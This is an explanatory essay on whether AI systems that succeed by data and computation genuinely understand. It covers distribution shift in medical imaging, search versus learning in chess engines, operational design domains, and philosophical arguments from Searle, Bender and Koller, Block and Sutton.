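# Brute-force computation, understanding, and AI failure outside its operating domain

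## What brute force, understanding and operating domain mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems often do well on material like what they learned from and badly when conditions change. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) acknowledged in *AlphaZero*, an account of DeepMind's game-playing program, that AI systems could master specific skills to a very high standard but often failed on slightly modified tasks. Researchers disagree about what such failures show. Critics hold that the systems succeed through processing power and fitted data, without grasping what the data mean, and therefore fail in unfamiliar conditions. Others hold that enough data and computation produce understanding. Many engineers set this dispute aside and ask only whether a system works reliably under the conditions its makers have stated.

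### How a network learns from examples

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function that takes in numbers encoding an image, a text or a chess position and outputs numbers encoding an answer. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, write a language model as a function *f* from text to text, whose weights θ determine its behaviour. These weights, or parameters, are adjustable numbers, and a large network has billions of them. They usually start at random values, so the network's answers are worthless at first.

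Training changes the values of the network's parameters. The training program runs a batch of examples through the network, compares the outputs with the right answers and computes a loss, a number that grows with the size of the errors. It then uses calculus to find which way to change each parameter to reduce the loss, and moves each one a little in that direction. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L the loss, ∇L its slope and η the size of the step. The program repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, over millions of batches, and the network ends up following a rule that nobody wrote down. Training computation is the total arithmetic this takes, and it grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of examples processed.

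To test the result, developers set some examples aside. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes the usual division into a training set for fitting the parameters, a validation set for monitoring progress, and a held-out test set for use only after training is over. A good score on the held-out set is evidence that the network has done more than memorise. But the held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples, often the same hospitals and machines. They therefore follow the training distribution, which is the range of examples the system learned from and how often each kind occurred. The score estimates how well the network will perform on new examples from that distribution.

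Castro and colleagues give a case where that estimate would be misleading. Suppose a research team collects prostate scans on a high-resolution machine, mostly from younger men, and a clinic then uses the trained model on ordinary scanners and older patients. The model may have learned that image quality predicts cancer risk. This is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what makes it right. The model could use the shortcut to score well on a held-out test from the same collection. Castro and colleagues add that if nothing is known about how the new conditions differ, performance there can be arbitrarily poor.

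### Search, lookup and fitting in chess

People who say that a machine works by brute force may mean any of three things. The first is search, which means trying out possibilities. A chess program considers each legal move, each reply and each answer to the reply, scores the positions where it stops, and works backwards on the assumption that both sides choose their best moves. The second is lookup of stored cases, as in an opening book that lists good replies to known openings. Lookup is exact for stored cases and useless for any other. The third is large-scale fitting, the training process described above. A fitted network gives an answer for every input, including inputs unlike any training example. The dispute is about how far to trust those answers.

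Chess programs based on search and programs based on fitting have both been champions, so the history of chess shows the difference well. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, relied on search. It examined up to 200 million possibilities a second, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How IBM's Deep Blue Beat World Champion Chess Player Garry Kasparov*. How it evaluated positions also mattered. Murray Campbell, one of its builders, credited part of the machine's improvement to chips that detected more patterns in a position and valued them more accurately.

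AlphaZero learned its values instead of taking them from human experts. It started with only the rules and played millions of games against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a network that takes a position and returns two things: **p**, a probability for each move, and *v*, an expected result between −1 (loss) and +1 (win). A search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses both to decide which lines to follow, favouring moves that look probable, lead to good values and have had few visits so far. Training then reduces the loss

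l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game and π is the share of the search's visits that went to each move. The first term brings the network's forecast closer to z, the second brings its move probabilities closer to π, and the last penalizes large parameters. A better network improves the search, which then produces better training targets.

Once trained, AlphaZero needed far less search than its rivals. In the 2018 evaluation by Silver and colleagues, it searched 60,000 positions a second, against roughly 60 million for Stockfish, then the strongest conventional engine (the preprint a year earlier gave 80,000 and 70 million). AlphaZero's speed was less than a three-thousandth of Deep Blue's. It won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish and lost six. The position counts somewhat understate AlphaZero's computation, because each position required a pass through a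 large network on specialised chips, and training had already used 5,000 such chips to generate games and 64 more to fit the parameters.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chess program that plays without search. Ruoss and colleagues collected 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, producing 15.3 billion estimates. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, then learned to predict those estimates. The largest version had 270 million parameters. To play, the program scores each legal move and picks the highest, without considering the opponent's replies. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues class as grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of 10,000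 chess puzzles.

Lookup cannot explain this. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, and nearly every new game soon reaches positions that no earlier game contained. The model's 270 million parameters also cannot hold a verbatim copy of 15.3 billion estimates. Search was still needed to make the training data, whose labels took Stockfish the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor. Against other programs, the transformer's rating was only 2299, perhaps because humans resign lost games and programs do not, or because programs punish small tactical mistakes more severely. When several moves looked completely winning, the transformer also tended not to settle on one way to win, so Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to confirm the win and choose among the moves.

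Later work supports the main finding without relying on Stockfish's labels. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines BT4, a network from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero that learned from self-play, as AlphaZero did. It reports grandmaster-level play from a single pass through the network. Search still adds a good deal of strength. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, an older Leela network was rated 2418 when it chose moves by its value estimates alone and 2858 with 400 search simulations per move. The strongest engines still combine a neural network with search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, on a computer-only list that is not comparable with Lichess.

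All these games were ordinary chess, and the test positions, though new, came from the same kind of games as the training positions. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) used a harder test, entering a weaker transformer in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start. The transformer lost 63% of those games, against 35% in standard one- to two-minute chess. But its Chess960 opponents were also stronger, with an average rating of 2041 against 1572 for its standard opponents, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the unfamiliar starting positions.

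### Three ways in which conditions change

A distribution shift is a difference between the examples a model was trained on and those it receives in use. Inputs that were absent from the training distribution, or very rare in it, are called out-of-distribution. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) sorts shifts by what changes and what stays the same. Let X be the input, such as a scan, and Y the correct answer, sick or healthy. Then P(X) is how often each kind of scan occurs, P(Y) is the share of sick patients, and P(Y|X) is the probability of sickness given a particular scan.

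For example, a hypothetical hospital scans 1,000 patients a month, 100 of whom have a certain cancer. Its network correctly flags 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900, so two out of three flagged patients have the cancer.

Now the hospital buys a new scanner with a different contrast. The patients are the same, but the network finds only 60 of the 100 cancers. This is covariate shift, in which P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays fixed. The right answer for a given image is still the same, but the network had learned to give it only for the kind of image it had seen. Real losses can be about this large. In *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation*, the F1 score of a network that graded tissue slides dropped from 0.71 to 0.39 on moderately abnormal cases when the slides came from another maker's scanner. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered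 by both missed cases and false alarms.) Such losses are not inevitable, since the tumour-outlining network in *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* kept its average overlap with the reference outlines between 82.9% and 84.6% on five scanners.

Castro and colleagues would classify the new scanner separately, as "acquisition shift", because the image changes but the patient's anatomy does not. The distinction has some merit, because if a shade of grey that used to indicate healthy tissue now indicates a tumour, then P(Y|X) has changed too, and the case no longer meets the strict definition of covariate shift.

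Suppose the network moves, with its old scanner, to a screening programme where only 10 people in 1,000 are sick. It still catches nine cancers in ten and wrongly flags one healthy person in twenty. That makes 9 correct flags and about 50 false ones, so the share of flagged people who are sick falls from 67% to 15%. This is called label shift. P(Y) changes, but P(X|Y), the way sick and healthy people look on a scan, does not. The network recognises cancer as well as before, and Bayes' rule gives the correction if the new share of sick people is known. That share can vary widely between sites. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 cases were malignant in one test set, 27 of 103 in another and 447 of 449 in a third.

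Finally, suppose doctors at the original hospital adopt a new guideline that counts smaller growths as cancer. Of every 1,000 patients, 60 who were classed as healthy under the old rule now count as sick, though their scans look the same. This is concept shift, a change in P(Y|X). Even a network that applied the old rule perfectly would miss 60 of the 160 patients who now count as sick. Unlabelled scans would not reveal the mistake, however many there were, so someone has to label cases under the new guideline.

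So an error count alone is a poor measure of a machine's competence. A doctor who had not heard of the new guideline would misjudge the same 60 patients, and nobody would conclude that the doctor does not understand cancer. The new scanner is a fairer test because its images still show the signs of disease. *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* found that networks trained on one manufacturer's breast images did significantly better on that manufacturer's images, but it also cites earlier work in which image processing affected radiologists, though less.

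In practice, these shifts tend to happen together. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* examined a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before a hospital system's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The remaining patients may well have been sicker, and COVID-19 was a new illness, so we can't tell from the alert rate how much of the rise was error.

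### Understanding

Under the working definition, a system understands something if its concepts track what makes an answer right, so that they still work when surface patterns change. Understanding in this sense can be partial. For example, a network might have a sound concept of a pinned piece in chess but none of a drawn ending. The definition also connects understanding with distribution shift, because a pattern that merely accompanied a concept may stop doing so when conditions change.

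Another chess game illustrates what "understanding" is meant to describe. A fortress is a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break into, however many extra pieces it has. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) describes a game in which Leela, using a transformer network, built a fortress from a lost position and drew. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still rated its own position as easily winning. For over 100 moves, its score stayed at a level that normally means a better than 99% chance of victory. A player with the concept of a fortress would have known that further moves were pointless. The paper concludes that its networks understand chess in a way closer to how humans do. One game is weak evidence for that, particularly as Leela was also searching, but it does show that a huge search can miss something a player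 would recognise by knowing the concept.

The meaning of "understanding" is disputed. Some philosophers reserve the word for beings with conscious experience, or for minds whose symbols are connected to the things they stand for. Others require only the right behaviour across a wide enough range of situations. Still others want evidence from inside the machine, such as evidence of a world model, which represents the states of some part of the world and how they change. The working sense leaves the question of consciousness open, so a critic can accept that a machine passes every test based on it and still deny that the machine understands.

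### Operating domain

A system's operating domain is the set of conditions within which it is meant, or has been shown, to work. The idea is most developed for road vehicles. SAE International, an engineering society, defines the "operational design domain" in its standard J3016 as the conditions under which a driving automation system is specifically designed to function. These include weather, geography, time of day and the features of road and traffic. A manufacturer might specify dry motorways by day, at up to 60 kilometres an hour. J3016 also grades automation by level, partly according to this domain. A Level 4 system drives without human help inside its domain and must bring the car to a safe state if it leaves, whereas a Level 5 system has no such limits.

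The operational design domain, the conditions a designer specifies for a system, can differ from the training distribution, the range of data the system learned from. For example, the specification may include heavy rain even though the training examples contained hardly any. In heavy rain, the system can then be within its stated domain but out-of-distribution. Only tests in heavy rain would show whether the specification is justified.

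Hospitals also draw such boundaries, though less formally. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* treats a new model of slide scanner as a "major change" that calls for comprehensive re-validation of the software that reads the slides. If a scanner is replaced with another of the same model, the guide accepts a more limited check, in which the laboratory compares the colours in scans of the same reference slide and confirms that the software's results stay within tolerances set in advance.

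## The view that AI processes data without grasping what it means

Some critics who blame AI's failures in unfamiliar conditions on a lack of understanding also claim that such machines could not understand anything, however well they performed. The two claims require different evidence, but people on both sides often treat them as one.

In 1986 the mathematician and philosopher Gian-Carlo Rota wondered whether AI would ever "crash the barrier of meaning". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, helped to organise a three-day workshop on this question in October 2018. In *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, Mitchell (2020) describes the barrier as the belief that people actually understand the situations they meet, while even the most advanced AI systems lack a humanlike understanding of the concepts their makers try to teach them. She suggested that this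 lack may be why the systems were brittle, failing on inputs only slightly different from their training examples. The workshop's thirty participants shared the intuition but could not define "understanding" and instead listed things that tend to go with it.

### From predictive patterns to failure

Critics start from the point that training rewards a network for using any regularity that helps it predict the answer. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, apply this to large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict the next word or piece of a word. On their account, a model asked who first walked on the Moon answers "Neil Armstrong" because those words most often come next in its training text. A model trained only on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers. They argue that an LLM's output looks like reasoning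 because the people who wrote the training text were reasoning.

Such a regularity may be only a shortcut. The Winograd schemas, test questions about pronouns, show how hard it is to keep shortcuts out of a test. A typical question is what "it" refers to in "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big". Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, so a reader seems to need some knowledge of objects and containers. The designers wanted questions that no program could answer with "cheap tricks". But later researchers found subtle statistical patterns in the questions, and Mitchell reports that programs could use these to do well without what we generally think of as understanding.

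Critics say that people hold concepts tied to what makes an answer right. The engineer Missy Cummings describes this as top-down reasoning, in which people use expectations from experience to fill gaps in what they sense. Bottom-up reasoning builds a picture from sensor data alone. The main example in Cummings (2021), *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, is a road where snow covers part of a lane marking. A driver sees the snow and the visible pieces of line, and infers where the rest must be. Cummings orders driving tasks by increasing uncertainty, from skills (keeping in lane) to rules (stopping at a stop sign), knowledge (recognising a stop sign behind leaves) and expertise (handling a junction with several conflicting signs). She argues that machine learning does well on skills when the sensors are reliable, but lacks the top-down reasoning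 that the more uncertain tasks require.

Participants in the Santa Fe workshop had a broader list, including an early sense of how objects behave, the ability to draw analogies, and causal models of whole situations. One of them proposed a test for the concept of jumping. A machine that had the concept could jump when told to, point out who else was jumping, act out a jump with two fingers, and avoid hitting the ceiling. The test is close to the working definition of understanding, since each task involves the same concept in a different surface pattern.

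Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of causal inference, argues that AI lacks a grasp of causation. He distinguishes three kinds of question: whether two things go together, what would happen if someone changed one of them, and what would have happened had things gone differently. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. Pearl has described deep learning as curve fitting, which handles only the first kind of question. Theorists have since tried to prove to what extent a system needs a causal model to cope with change.

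As long as a shortcut and the right concept give the same answers, nobody can tell from the answers which one a system is using. When conditions change, the two can give different answers, and a machine that relies on the shortcut fails where a person would adapt. Cummings cites researchers who made a vision system read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit by putting four black and white stickers on it. She also describes a driverless shuttle that stopped behind a tractor-trailer. The truck's driver backed up slowly, expecting the shuttle to give way as a human driver would, and hit it.

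Engineers usually respond to such failures by collecting more examples. Cummings compares this to plugging a dyke with a finger, because every new sensor, and every new set of conditions it is used in, requires another large batch of data. Mitchell (2026), in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, makes the point with a Sesame Street picture book that Deborah Raji and colleagues had applied to AI in 2021. The Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. After many rooms he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds the outdoors. Mitchell argues that training data can likewise cover more and more cases but will always leave some out.

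The argument shows how a system could score well without understanding, but not that any particular system has done so, because the pattern that best predicts the answer is sometimes the actual reason the answer is right. If the training data vary enough that every shortcut sometimes fails, a network can lower its loss further by learning something closer to the concept. More data might then bring the network closer to the concept as well as widen the region the data cover. For example, Ruoss and colleagues' searchless chess program chose good moves in positions it had never seen.

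Some of the examples are also weaker than they seem. Cummings mentions that the shuttle had no ability to drive in reverse, so it could not have backed away even if it had understood the truck driver's intentions perfectly. Her cases come from road and medical systems of 2020 or earlier, and while they are good evidence about those systems, they are poor evidence about what learning from data can ever achieve.

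### What Mitchell and Marcus say now

Mitchell has kept to her main position while the systems have improved. In her newsletter, *AI: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, she reviewed evidence in 2025 for and against the idea that language models had developed world models. By March 2026 she was describing "jagged intelligence", meaning brilliant performance one moment and surprisingly simple errors the next. According to *AI sounds smart but still doesn't understand* (2026), radio station KPCW's summary of its interview with her, she thinks people's growing trust in such machines is more dangerous than the mistakes themselves. In her essay on Smith, she credits AI with gold medals in mathematics competitions, complex computer code and predictions of protein structure, but maintains that it still cannot deal reliably with "everything else".

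The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has had to adjust more, because he made more specific claims. In *Math is hard* (2023), he wrote that language models do not truly understand multiplication, no matter how much data they train on. His evidence was MathGLM, a two-billion-parameter model that had trained on 50 million arithmetic records and still got many long multiplications wrong. Anyone who knows the procedure can multiply numbers of any length, given time and paper, so errors that grow with length suggest that a system has learned something else. Marcus wants AI to combine neural networks with the older tradition of explicit symbols and rules. In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, he argues that a proper world model must contain structured, directly retrievable knowledge of time, space, causality, people and objects.

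In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus criticise claims that AI already has general intelligence, arguing that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the birds could then do the same with new photographs, but this does not show that pigeons can reason flexibly about people. Their more recent example compares how humans and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave firm verdicts.

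That is useful evidence, but it fits poorly with their thesis that similar behaviour reveals nothing about the process behind it. The models' behaviour, specifically their level of confidence when the evidence was poor, revealed the difference in process. This suggests that well-chosen tests can reveal differences that an overall score hides.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called this "truly, genuinely amazing" and compared it to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which he described as a special-purpose use of brute force that did not generalise to much else. He argued that Alpöge had guided the work for months. The proof also relied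 on Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and on a library of over two million lines of mathematics written for it, and medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus also complained that the proof ran to 250,000 pages, but Alpöge later said that this figure was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, put the real length at about 60,000 pages.

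The comparison is loose, since Deep Blue could only play chess and Claude is a general-purpose model. Marcus's point about checking is stronger, and it differs from his 2023 objection that more data would not give these models a grasp of arithmetic. He now doubts that their success in mathematics will carry over to fields where no program can check the answers.

### The claim that such machines cannot understand at all

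The best-known argument for the stronger claim is the Chinese Room, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle asks us to imagine a person in a sealed room who receives questions written in Chinese, a language the person does not know. *Computational Complexity in the Chinese Room* describes these messages as "incomprehensible squiggles". A rulebook in English gives rules for which symbols to send out in response, based only on the symbols' shapes. The rules are so good that Chinese speakers outside think a native speaker wrote the answers, yet the person in the room understands none of the Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running a program also just handles symbols by their form, so running a program cannot by itself amount to understanding.

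The most common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the person in the room is only one part of the system. Nobody expects a single brain cell to understand Chinese, and perhaps the person, the rulebook and the notes together do understand it. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The person would then be the whole system, but would still not know what any of the symbols meant. His opponents reply that the memorised program might amount to a second mind, whose understanding the first could not report. Neither side has an experiment that would settle this, because both expect the person to behave in the same way.

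The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, though it has never seen anything the messages are about. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the speakers. It handles small talk easily, but when the other speaker reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it cannot help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate by it, and conclude that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning.

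Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller describe a failure, but the octopus fails partly because it has read so little. Chatbots now give useful advice about bears and sticks because people have written a lot about both. Bender and Koller could accept this and still maintain that the chatbot does not know what a bear is, but they would need to support that claim with something other than the octopus's failed answer.

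The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who had earlier worked as a computer scientist at Xerox, distinguished reckoning from judgment in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Reckoning is the calculating power at which AI excels. Judgment, in Mitchell's account of Smith's view, is deliberate, fair-minded thought, grounded in ethical commitment and suited to the situation. It requires a system to distinguish appearance from reality and to care about the difference. Smith thought that even dividing the world into objects took intelligence. Mitchell adds that language models skip this work because they learn from text in which people have already done it.

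Smith expected people to live one day with synthetic intelligent creatures, but he denied that any existing or proposed approach to AI would lead to genuine intelligence. He also feared that people would rely on reckoning systems in situations that call for judgment.

### Whether words need contact with the world

Much of this dispute concerns grounding, or how symbols come to refer to anything outside the system that uses them. A dictionary defines each word by other words, so someone who knew no Chinese could look up words in a Chinese dictionary forever without learning what any of them meant. The Santa Fe Institute gives the example of the word "tickle", which ChatGPT can use correctly in a sentence although it cannot feel the sensation. The institute reports that one position discussed at a later workshop there was that language models cannot understand even in principle, because they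 lack experience or mental models of the world.

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill dispute the premise that meaning depends on such contact. They argue that much of a word's meaning lies in its conceptual role, or how the concept relates to other concepts in the same mind. People can know what "unicorn" means even though there are no unicorns to point to. They connect the concept with horses, horns and legends, and those connections guide what they infer from it. If meaning works this way, a system could learn a good deal of it from text. Piantadosi and Hill add that no one can tell whether a model has meanings from its training data or training objective alone. Researchers would have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

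Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière accept that reference matters and argue that language models may have it. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) distinguishes several kinds of grounding, including links to the senses and links between words, and identifies reference to the world as the one in dispute. It draws on a theory from the philosophy of biology, which holds that a heart has the function of pumping blood because natural selection preserved hearts for pumping it. Similarly, an internal state may represent a fact if it carries information about that fact and training preserved the state for that reason. Training on human ratings could preserve states for that reason when raters reward true answers, because an answer's truth depends on the world and not only on other text. Coelho Mollo and Millière also conclude that a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient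 for grounding.

These replies weaken the inference that a system means nothing by its words because it was trained only on text. They do not address Smith's requirement that a system care whether it is right, and they would not persuade someone who, like Searle, thinks that understanding requires a conscious mind. Mitchell's workshop ended without settling a similar question, how truly understanding something differs from merely representing it, as a thermostat represents temperature.

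### Why failures are no evidence for Searle

In Searle's Chinese room argument, the person in the room never gives a wrong answer, because Searle's point was that even perfect answers would not show understanding. His argument therefore does not predict failures, in familiar conditions or unfamiliar ones. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Searle's thesis is that running a program is never enough for understanding, and it applies equally to good programs and bad ones. How likely a vision system is to fail on a stop sign with stickers depends on how good its program is, so the failure is equally likely whether the thesis is true or false. The failure is therefore not evidence for or against the thesis.

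An AI's successes cannot refute Searle either. The title of Scott Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) borrows a term from a 2021 paper in which Bender and others called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that string words together by probability without reference to meaning. Aaronson, a complexity theorist, used the term ironically and had to explain this to readers who thought he was belittling the models. His irony answers anyone who expected such systems to be bad at mathematics, but Searle would have said that the proof was correct and that the machine had not understood it.

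Unlike Searle's argument, the argument from shortcuts predicts failures and would lose support if they stopped. Critics who cite a machine's mistakes are relying on the argument from shortcuts. If they respond to each improvement by saying that the machine still does not "really" understand, they have switched to Searle's argument and can no longer use the mistakes as evidence.

### Block's lookup table

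In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He imagined a machine whose programmers have listed every conversation that a person could type within an hour and in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps the replies his Aunt Bertha would give. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types out the next line. It repeats this for the hour, each time finding a conversation that begins with everything typed so far. The machine responds sensibly to anything, but Block said it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

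Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. This claim is narrower than Searle's, because Block rules out one kind of process and allows that a machine with its own means of learning and solving problems could be intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, disputes even this narrower claim, arguing that the nature of the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its inner workings, reveals its lack of intelligence.

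No one could build the table. Suppose the vocabulary is 10,000 words, or 10⁴, and the machine must have an answer ready for every possible input of 100 words. Each of the 100 places can hold any of the 10⁴ words, so the number of inputs is

(10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if each atom could store a whole entry, the table would need the atoms of 10³²⁰ such universes.

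Most of those inputs are gibberish, so the fair comparison is with meaningful ones. Block discusses an estimate, which he calls utterly arbitrary, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. Five such sentences, or 100 words, can be combined in 10⁷⁵ ways, a hundred-thousandth of the number of atoms. But a sixth sentence raises the total to 10⁹⁰, ten billion times the number of atoms, and an hour's conversation of 100 sentences gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰. Leaving out the gibberish therefore lets the table cover only a few more sentences.

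The size of the table did not trouble Block, because he was attacking a definition, and a counterexample to a definition only has to be logically possible. For real machines, however, size matters a great deal. In a 2011 essay on philosophy and computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require, Aaronson used the table to argue against the idea that no computer could ever converse like a person. Any human conversation has a finite length, so in principle a computer could look up the right replies in a table. Someone who thinks that computers cannot converse like people must therefore claim that every program for doing so would be impossibly large or slow, and nobody has shown that. Because a full table would be so large, a machine that copes with open-ended conversation and fits in a building must work out most of its replies from something far smaller than a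 list of them.

Aaronson also discusses a reply to Searle's Chinese Room. Some critics say the story persuades because it invites us to imagine something like a giant table of stored answers. They argue that a compact program with the same abilities would have to represent abstract concepts and have some capacity to learn and reason, so it is less obvious that such a program would understand nothing. Aaronson found this reply interesting but was reluctant to take a side. Block had already described a compact machine that he thought unintelligent, one that reproduces what a person would type by computing the paths of all the particles in that person's body. The AI researcher François Chollet later proposed a measure of intelligence based on how efficiently a system learns new tasks rather than on stored answers.

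A machine that handles open-ended inputs can't rely on memorisation alone, because the table it would need is too large. It can use a compact rule instead, but that rule can still be wrong. Castro and colleagues' prostate model, for example, might have learned a rule like "sharp images mean cancer", which takes far less space to store than a catalogue of scans and gives an answer for every new patient.

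## The view that enough data and computation produce understanding

A machine that handles open-ended inputs has to rely on compact rules, and critics expect it to settle on the wrong ones. Defenders of scale (more data, larger networks and more computation) expect the rules to improve as the data become more varied and the networks more capable. Some of them think a system will eventually acquire the concepts that critics say it lacks. Others claim only that scale has worked better than anything else researchers have tried.

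### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known statement of the narrower claim. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation ultimately work best, by a large margin. His first example was chess, where Deep Blue's search beat programs built on human expertise. Go researchers spent years using human knowledge to avoid search, and did far better once they turned to large-scale search and self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, statistical models that did much more computation beat entrants that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers later replaced hand-designed edge detectors with neural networks.

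In each case, Sutton wrote, researchers built their own knowledge into their systems, which helped at first. Progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from search or learning on a larger scale. He argued that because the cost of computation falls exponentially, methods that can use more of it keep improving, while methods that depend on experts' knowledge do not. He wanted researchers to build in only the means of discovery and let machines learn about space and objects for themselves.

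The essay does not claim that such machines understand anything or that scale is sufficient. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) separates Sutton's argument from the popular slogan "Scale Is All You Need", accepting that scale is necessary but denying that it can explain recent progress by itself. Sutton's evidence is a handful of famous successes chosen in hindsight. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes the debate between scale and built-in structure as mostly assertion and isolated demonstration. In 2025 Sutton himself called the lesson an observation about one period of history, which need not apply to the next 70 years.

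A week after the essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that deep learning's successes still depended on human ingenuity, applied in a different place. The image-labelling networks of the time were convolutional, meaning that their designers had built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. People also chose the architecture, assembled the training set and wrote the labels. The networks performed worse where designers had left something out. Brooks thought that the vision system that misread a stop sign with stickers on it as a speed limit sign lacked colour constancy, the ability to see a surface as the same colour in different light. People know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white.

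Later work went partly against Brooks. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2020) trained transformers to classify pictures, using much less built-in knowledge of how images work than convolutional networks have. The transformers did worse than comparable convolutional networks after training on 1.3 million images, but better after training on 300 million. The built-in knowledge had substituted for data, as Sutton would have predicted, and was useful while data were scarce. Brooks's other complaints, about electricity, special-purpose chips and the slowing of Moore's law, concern the cost of scale and give no reason to doubt what it could achieve if someone paid for it.

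### Why prediction might require understanding

The step from better performance to understanding needs a further argument about what good prediction involves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has illustrated it with a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the murderer on the last page. A reader who has followed the clues can predict the name, but a system that uses only which words tend to occur together can do little better than guess among the suspects.

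The general version treats prediction as compression. If a model gives the next word a probability p, a suitable code can store that word in −log₂ p bits, so a word with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a word with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. A model that predicts a text better can therefore store it in a smaller file. There are 100 million sums of two whole numbers between 0 and 9,999. A network trained on only twenty of them can memorise the answers, but one that has to predict millions with a limited number of parameters would do better to learn how to carry, because the procedure takes up far less room than the list. Past some point, the most compact way to predict varied data is to represent whatever produces them. People write about illnesses, machines, quarrels and the weather, so on this argument a network that predicts enough of their writing will come to represent much of the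 world.

This would explain a result that surprised researchers. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out that earlier networks usually learned one task, such as translation, from labelled examples, but models trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) turned out to handle a vast range of tasks. They reject the inference that a system with such a simple objective can only have memorised patterns. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, notes that next-token prediction describes how developers train the base model but does not fully describe the product people use. Developers train the model further on instructions and human ratings, then connect it to tools whose results it can read and act on.

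The argument's weak point is the word "cheapest". A rule that a programmer can write in a few lines may be hard for a particular network to represent or for gradient descent to find. MathGLM, which Marcus cited, never became reliable at long multiplication. A network may also find another compact pattern that predicts just as well within the data, as happened when researchers trained networks on planetary orbits and looked for Newton's law of gravity.

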